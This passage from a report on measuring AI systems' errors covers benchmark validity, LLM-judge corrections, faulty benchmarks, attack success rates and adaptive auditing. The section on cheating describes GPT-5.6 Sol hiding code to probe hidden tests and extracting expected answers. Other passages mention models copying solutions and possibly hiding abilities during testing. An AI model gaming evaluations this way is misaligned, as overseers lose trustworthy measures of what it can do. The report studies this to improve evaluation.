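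Few benchmarks meet these standards. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Broad terms cause the same problem in safety research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three of the five kinds of validity to grade studies of whether people could lose control of AI systems.

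A benchmark that falls short can still support a narrower claim, which may be all that a customer with a specific task needs.

### Published questions and hidden ones

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Evaluators call this contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions, and would get a share a of the rest right, its score will be:

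m + (1 − m)a

A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score 72%. Its error rate on the test is 28%, but on new questions it would be 40%. A larger test with the same share of memorised answers would give a narrower interval around the wrong figure. Reusing old questions makes contamination more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some data from existing ones.

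The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Organisations can supply a private dataset with a task, or submit a model. NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. It posts the results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad score.

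NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which use images. By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* had scores for only one system, an unnamed "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Task | Trials | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the state of a quantum dot (a tiny semiconductor device) from a plot of measurements | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
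| Check whether software has correctly identified variants in a small region of the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of false-positive and false-negative rates | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The metric for the genome result gives equal weight to the false-positive and false-negative rates. If it is their plain average, as its name suggests, tossing a coin would score 0.5 whatever the mix of cases, so the example model did worse than chance. The interval is too narrow for bad luck to be a likely explanation. These scores can't show whether hidden data gives different results from public benchmarks, because they cover only one model and NIST has not published that model's scores on comparable public questions alongside them.

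The programme is still at an early stage. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans four phases, eventually reaching hundreds of tests, and promises a leaderboard that names each model and reports uncertainty.

Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't make the questions representative. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes or judge how closely the questions resemble their own work. If developers can submit many versions of a model and see each score, they can gradually tune it to the hidden questions without reading them.

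### What average accuracy hides

Benchmarks also differ from real use in how often someone tries each task. A customer usually asks once, in their own words, and wants to know whether the system will work this time. Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed at the same task. Suppose each of these invented agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) attempts 100 tasks, five times per task.

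| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 60 tasks, always fails on 40 | Has a 60% chance of success on every attempt |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks with five successes in five | 60% | 8% |

A company could learn which 40 tasks agent A fails on and give those tasks to people, but staff would have to check every result from agent B.

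*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences by calculating (2r − 1)² for each task, where r is the observed success rate over five runs, and averaging over all tasks. The result is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Agent A's true consistency is 1 and agent B's is 0.04. But with only five runs per task, agent B's measured consistency would average about 0.23, because a few runs often agree by chance.

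This is one of twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, predictability, safety and robustness to changed conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

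Consistency remained low for all the models, including the newest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, though accuracy rose substantially. The models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that returned an error, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A benchmark with only one wording of each task can't detect this weakness.

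Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but the models they tested were far from perfect, so their reliability could differ from their accuracy. The results come from two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and might be different with others. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent than in these tests.

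### A realistic test with 153 novices

Sometimes the best way to make a test represent real use is to recreate that use. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with real laboratory work.

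Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitated the steps for making a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

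The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small because the tasks turned out harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval for the ratio includes 2.1, so the trial didn't exclude even the relative effect it was designed to detect. It did exclude a 40% success rate for novices using models under these conditions, because the exact interval for that rate is about 1.4% to 12.8%. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people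 in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

Secondary results suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with models also tended to get further through each task. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and an analysis chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

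Because the researchers randomly assigned access to the models, they could attribute a large enough difference in the main outcome to that access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this internal validity and distinguishes it from external validity, which is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks or system versions. External validity is the harder problem here. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks, so even someone who completed all of them might not manage a whole project alone.

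Other differences could make the trial understate the danger. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use, a weakness that newer models or specialised biology tools may have reduced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since a determined attacker could practise for longer and use better tools.

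## What if the scoring is wrong?

The judge that scores a test also makes mistakes, so a reported error rate is the share of outputs the judge flagged. That share includes false alarms and leaves out errors the judge missed.

Testers who know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for both. Let p be the true share of harmful outputs, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge flags a share s of the harmful outputs and a share 1 − c of the harmless ones, so:

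flagged rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c) = p(s + c − 1) + 1 − c

Solving for p gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

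Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5% flags 200 of 10,000 outputs as harmful, or 2%. The corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.015)/(0.80 − 0.015), or about 0.64%. That means about 64 of the outputs are harmful. The judge caught about 51 of them, and its other 149 or so flags are false alarms. The uncorrected rate is about three times the corrected one.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 98% instead of 98.5%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 1.27%. At 97.5% the formula gives a negative rate, so that specificity doesn't fit the result. Changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% only moves the corrected rate to 0.73% or 0.56%. Specificity matters more here because harmless outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

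Testers usually estimate both figures by asking people to label some of the outputs. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that allows for this:

standard error = √(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s + c − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ outputs harmless and m₁ harmful. If m₀ is 1,000 and m₁ is 100 in the example, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.7%. Uncertainty about the specificity causes 88% of the variance, so having the judge score a million more outputs would hardly help. Having people check all 200 flagged outputs would help more. Once they have found the 51 harmful ones, false alarms no longer affect the estimate, and the tester only has to estimate how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

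An uncertain judge also makes it harder to show that a system meets a safety threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the threshold into a flagged rate and then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With the judge above, a true harm rate of 1% corresponds to a flagged rate of 2.29%. If the developer knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, it could claim a harm rate below 1% when the judge flagged less than 2.04% of 10,000 outputs, so the observed 2% would just pass. If the developer instead estimates sensitivity and specificity from the 1,100 human labels, the limit drops to 1.61% and the same system fails. To pass, it would need a corrected harm rate below about 0.14%.

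### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. An AI judge scores every output and people score a random sample. The tester measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate on that sample, and adjusts the judge's rate on the other outputs by the same amount:

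estimate = judge's rate on the other outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

In an invented test of 10,000 answers, people label a random 500 and the judge marks 12% of the other 9,500 as errors. These are the results for the 500:

| | People: error | People: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: error | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Judge: no error | 10 | 425 | 435 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

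The judge's rate on the sample is 13% and the human rate is 10%, so the judge is 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9%.

The interval's standard error has two parts. One is the variance of the judge's scores divided by 9,500, which is small. The other is the variance of the difference between the human and judge scores, divided by 500. This difference is zero for the 465 answers on which the judge and the people agree, so it varies less than the human scores do (0.069 compared with 0.090). The square root of the sum of the two parts is 1.2 points.

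A refined version, PPI++, lets the tester choose how much weight to give the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as:

estimate = human rate + λ(judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, the tester ignores the judge, and if it is 1, the result is the same as before. The tester chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Here that λ is about 0.56.

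| Method | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 9,500 scores alone | 12.0% | 11.3%–12.7% |
| 500 human labels alone | 10.0% | 7.4%–12.6% |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 8.7% | 5.6%–11.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 6.6%–11.4% |
| PPI++ | 9.4% | 7.4%–11.4% |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it only describes how often the judge flags an answer. The correction by sensitivity and specificity does worse than ignoring the judge altogether, because its interval is wider than the one from human labels alone. PPI++ gives the same precision as about 860 human labels, according to a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning:

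effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.44, so even an unlimited number of machine scores would be worth no more than about 890 human labels. Arawjo advises testers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not to use a judge below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test. Testers must choose the labelled outputs at random and must not use them to improve the judge's instructions, since the judge would then look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the rest.

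Lee and colleagues work out when correcting an AI judge's scores for its sensitivity and specificity beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the easiest case, where half the outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, both must be above 99%. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

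This older correction remains valid when errors are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. When there are few human labels, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests adding assumed limits on the judge's error rates. This should help if the limits are right, but the tester needs some grounds for choosing them.

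### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often report that their AI judge agrees well with people and then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge in the example agrees with people on 93% of answers. Its kappa is 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement", but it found 30% more errors than people did.

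Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems with no real difference, so a sound test at the usual threshold would report one only 5% of the time. In one case, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to a false difference about 37% of the time. For scores on a rating scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because when a judge's scores have little random noise, any remaining bias looks like a real difference.

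Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one system. AI judges tend to prefer longer and more confident answers, answers in a certain position, and their own answers. If system A writes longer answers than system B, the judge may prefer A even though the two are equally good. Testing on more questions doesn't remove this bias. Arawjo therefore wants researchers to correct AI judges' scores however high the agreement is, which seems right whenever a decision depends on a small difference.

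The judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler had two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. He measured each judge by its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. It is 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma 4 scored 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's.

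Measuring a judge once and reusing the result for every model reduces labelling costs, but it can rank the models wrongly. In one biology comparison, Fiedler found that it put the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. Both judges were more consistent on maths questions, so the risk varies by subject, but a tester can't know how large it is without labelling some of each model's answers.

Testers can also let the judge decline difficult cases. In the method of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first looks for evidence on the web and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The method limits the error rate only among the cases the judge decides. Testers also need to report how many cases the judge did not decide, as with inconclusive answers in forensic studies.

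### When the test questions are faulty

Even a judge that applies the answer key perfectly will give wrong scores if the key is wrong. As AI systems improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their reported errors. Suppose every correct answer is marked wrong on 10% of a benchmark's questions. A system that fails half of the sound questions will have a reported error rate of 55%, with less than a fifth of it due to the faulty questions. A system that fails only 2% of the sound questions will have a reported rate of 11.8%, with 85% of it due to the faulty questions.

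Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* lists other faults, such as ambiguous questions and formatting problems that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Three audits in 2026 showed how common such faults can be in well-known benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault in the code and has to fix it, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

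- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16.4% of the 500. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out, so even careful checking missed many faults.

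The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. Some models had also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for the real project. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both figures could be too low.

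Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones, even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks. Adding the share of broken tasks to the score therefore would not correct it.

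Other reviewers used different definitions of a broken task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken, because a task with lax tests is broken but solvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

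FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble even though mathematicians had written and checked the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The error rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports in its summary *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the old scores understated what the models could do but were still useful for comparing them.

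### How should cheating count?

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else in a test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

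METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
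| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval for METR's usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates, because it allows for chance but not for the choice of rule.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which METR didn't observe. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules.

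The usual rule is the best of the three for a customer who needs work done within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model can do. METR considered none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. To get a better measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

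## What changes when testers search for failures?

To estimate how often a system fails, testers draw cases at random and count the failures. A red team, which deliberately attacks the system, chooses the cases most likely to make it fail, changes its approach after each attempt and often stops once it finds a failure. A verified harmful output gives the developer a fault to fix, but the number of successful attacks doesn't show how often users will encounter that fault.

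### Why an attack success rate is not an error rate

Red teams often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be getting an answer to a particular harmful request, and the team may make many attempts at each goal. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

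| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The same system can therefore have an attack success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the team makes one attempt per request or 100. The 63% is relevant to a developer who expects attackers to try each request 100 times. Neither figure is the error rate in use, because most users don't make harmful requests.

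Testers can't convert a one-attempt success rate into a 100-attempt rate unless they know how the successes are distributed across requests. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt against system A, while on system B one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. Both systems have a one-attempt rate of 1%, but after 100 attempts per request, the rate is 63% for system A and 1% for system B.

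Published comparisons have mixed success rates from single attempts with rates from many attempts. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge called harmful. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best attack method scored 88% on that model. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

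### Why ordinary intervals stop working

Choosing each test after seeing the last one biases the observed error rate. If a system handles ten equally common kinds of question, with an error rate of 1% on nine of them and 40% on the tenth, its error rate in use is 4.9%. A tester who notices the weak kind early might use 30 of 50 tests on it, and would then expect an observed error rate of about 24%. That is neither the rate in use nor the rate on the weak kind, so a confidence interval around 24% would not be a valid interval for either.

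Deciding when to stop based on the results so far causes a separate problem, even if the tester draws every case at random. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate at one sample size chosen in advance, but the chance that it does so at every sample size is much lower. A tester who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-alarm risk of about 19%, and this risk approaches 100% as the number of batches grows.

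Testers can correct both problems if they know how likely each case was to be picked. They reweight the results to match real use, as in importance sampling, and use an interval that holds at all sample sizes at once. *CELEUS* (2026) describes one such method, which picks informative samples and stops at a target precision, with an interval that remains valid throughout. Red-teamers who follow hunches usually can't say how likely they were to pick a given case, so most searches can't be corrected this way.

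### An audit that allows peeking

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask whether the system has a failure mode instead of estimating its average error rate. They define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a minimum share of real use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q.

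Their method tests two opposed null hypotheses, which are claims that a test tries to refute. The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null hypothesis is that, within a budget of m tests, the auditor's way of choosing cases will settle on one. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor fixes q, the minimum group size, the budget m and an acceptable false-alarm risk α.
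2. The auditor picks a group of cases, using anything learned so far, and draws one case from it at random.
3. The judge marks the answer right or wrong. The auditor multiplies a running evidence score, which starts at 1, by the probability of that result if accuracy were some way below q, divided by its probability if accuracy were exactly q.
4. If the score reaches 1/α, the auditor stops and reports a failure mode. Otherwise the auditor picks another group.
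5. From test m onwards, the auditor also keeps a second score, which grows when accuracy is above q. If that score reaches 1/α first, the system passes.

Suppose q is 85%, the lower accuracy is 60% and α is 5%, so the evidence score has to reach 20. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71.

| Test | Answer | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 2.7 |
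| 2 | right | 1.9 |
| 3 | wrong | 5.0 |
| 4 | wrong | 13.4 |
| 5 | right | 9.4 |
| 6 | wrong | 25.2 |

The auditor can stop after the sixth test. The method resembles a bet in which the gambler's stake is multiplied by 2.67 after each wrong answer and by 0.71 after each right one. If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is higher, the gambler loses on average. When no failure mode exists, the bet is fair or losing for every group the auditor could choose, so choosing groups cleverly doesn't help.

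The threshold of 1/α follows from Ville's inequality. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average will average at most 1 when the auditor stops, whatever the stopping rule. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the score reached 20 in more than 5% of audits, those audits alone would push the average above 1, because 20 × 5% = 1. So false alarms occur in at most 5% of audits, even if the auditor checks the score after every test.

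The second score can't start before test m, because an auditor who has found nothing after ten tests might still find a fault on the eleventh. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test m, no valid method can pass a sound system more often than the false-alarm risk α. After that, if the score compares 95% accuracy with 85%, 27 correct answers in a row are enough to pass the system. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

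An auditor may take a while to find a weak group, and early correct answers lower the evidence score. The best-performing version of the method therefore splits the initial stake among scores that start at different tests, and adjusts the assumed accuracy as results come in.

### What did the audits find?

In the first experiment, the researchers simulated a system answering the 448 GPQA questions. It was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics, but in the worst version only 25% to 40% accurate in chemistry. They ran each audit 100 times, with at most 250 tests each time. The adaptive auditor, a program, used each question's text to predict how likely the system was to answer correctly, and concentrated on the questions where that likelihood was lowest. It found the fault more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that already knew where the fault was could finish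 in 15 to 25 tests.

The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system's output matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Agreement was below the threshold q, set at 83%, in 11 categories. Over 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without prior information about which they were. The correlation between how often it tested a category and the system's accuracy there was −0.84.

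These results show the method can work with few labels, which matters when a doctor or social worker has to check every answer. But the faults were large, with chemistry making up 42% of the GPQA questions and the weak categories 39% of the clinical comparisons. The researchers also knew the answers beforehand, so the experiments don't show how quickly the method would find a small fault that nobody suspects.

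### What does passing an audit certify?

If a system has a failure mode and the auditor never tests where it occurs, both null hypotheses are false. The system may then pass, and the pass is statistically correct because this auditor wouldn't have found the fault. This happened often in the GPQA experiment when the auditor followed a fixed plan. A pass shows only that the auditor had not settled on failing groups by the end of the budget.

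Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would certify the whole system if the budget were unlimited and the auditor were sure to settle eventually on a failure mode whenever one existed. Real budgets are limited, so how convincing a pass is depends on the auditor's skill. In the GPQA experiment, sound systems passed at high rates, but the better auditors needed many more tests to pass them because these auditors kept finding the hardest questions.

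Even a perfect auditor would miss rare failures because of how the method defines a failure mode. If q is 85% and the minimum group is 5% of cases, the system could fail every time on 0.5% of cases and be 95% accurate on the rest without having a failure mode. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from each group as it occurs in real use. Auditors who write their own questions learn how the system performs on their mix of questions, which may differ from what users send.

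*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It also uses a running score, so testers can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. The data came from 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance of a new kind started at about 15%, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%. Letting a cheaper judge do most of the labelling cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

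Li and colleagues' method can account for testers who favour some tasks over others, but only if the probability of selecting each task is known, which it isn't when a red team chooses tasks freely. The bound also treats a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one. If a failure too rare to appear in testing could do unlimited damage, no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm.

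### How much is a failed search worth?

When a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities. Kaur uses q₁ for the probability that the procedure finds harm in a system that has the fault, and q₀ for the probability that it reports harm in a system that is acceptably safe. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the fault is present by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The table uses her illustrative rates and starts from even odds.

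| q₁ (fault present) | q₀ (acceptable system) | Failed campaigns | Odds on the fault divided by | Remaining probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |

Suppose one type of campaign has a 90% chance of success against a faulty system and a 10% chance against a sound one, while for another type the chances are 90% and 85%. One failed campaign of the first type is stronger evidence that a system is sound than five of the second. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is faulty, and gets 3.17 bits for the single campaign and 2.92 for the five. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the single campaign if it had to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.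 All the campaigns in the table have the same 90% success rate against faulty systems, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which are informative.

When testers search for failures, a trial is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone, ideally a different person, has to start again without knowing what the first expert learned.

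To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. They run the same campaign on it and count how often they find the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish the result. Testers also need more than a few runs. If they find the fault in 9 of 10 campaigns, the exact 95% interval for q₁ is about 56% to almost 100%. If q₁ is at the bottom of that range and q₀ is still 0.1, a failed search divides the odds by only 2 instead of 9.

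The control also has to resemble the system under test, or the q₁ measured on it may be too high. A fault that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and the system under test might hide its abilities during tests. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because testers need a system they already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit, but doing so understates the value of a failed search.

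### Weak searches for dangerous capabilities

The same reasoning applies when testers look for a dangerous capability and don't find it. If their prompts, tools or budget are too limited to bring out the capability, q₁ is low and the failed search is only weak evidence that the capability is absent. Evaluators call this under-elicitation.

The Naptime project showed that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit every vulnerability in a set of which it had exploited only 5% in an earlier test. This result serves as an accidental positive control for the earlier test. It implies that the test's q₁, its chance of detecting an ability the model has, was about 5%. Even if the test never reported a false success, an evaluator who gave the model a 50% chance of being able to exploit a particular vulnerability should have lowered that estimate only to about 49% after seeing the model fail.

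A tight limit on how much text a model can process is a common cause of understated scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a typical 64,000. Larger limits substantially improved scores on that exam, on FrontierMath, on a benchmark of command-line tasks and on cyberattack tasks, but helped less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large limits, so a test that keeps its old limit may understate progress more with each generation.

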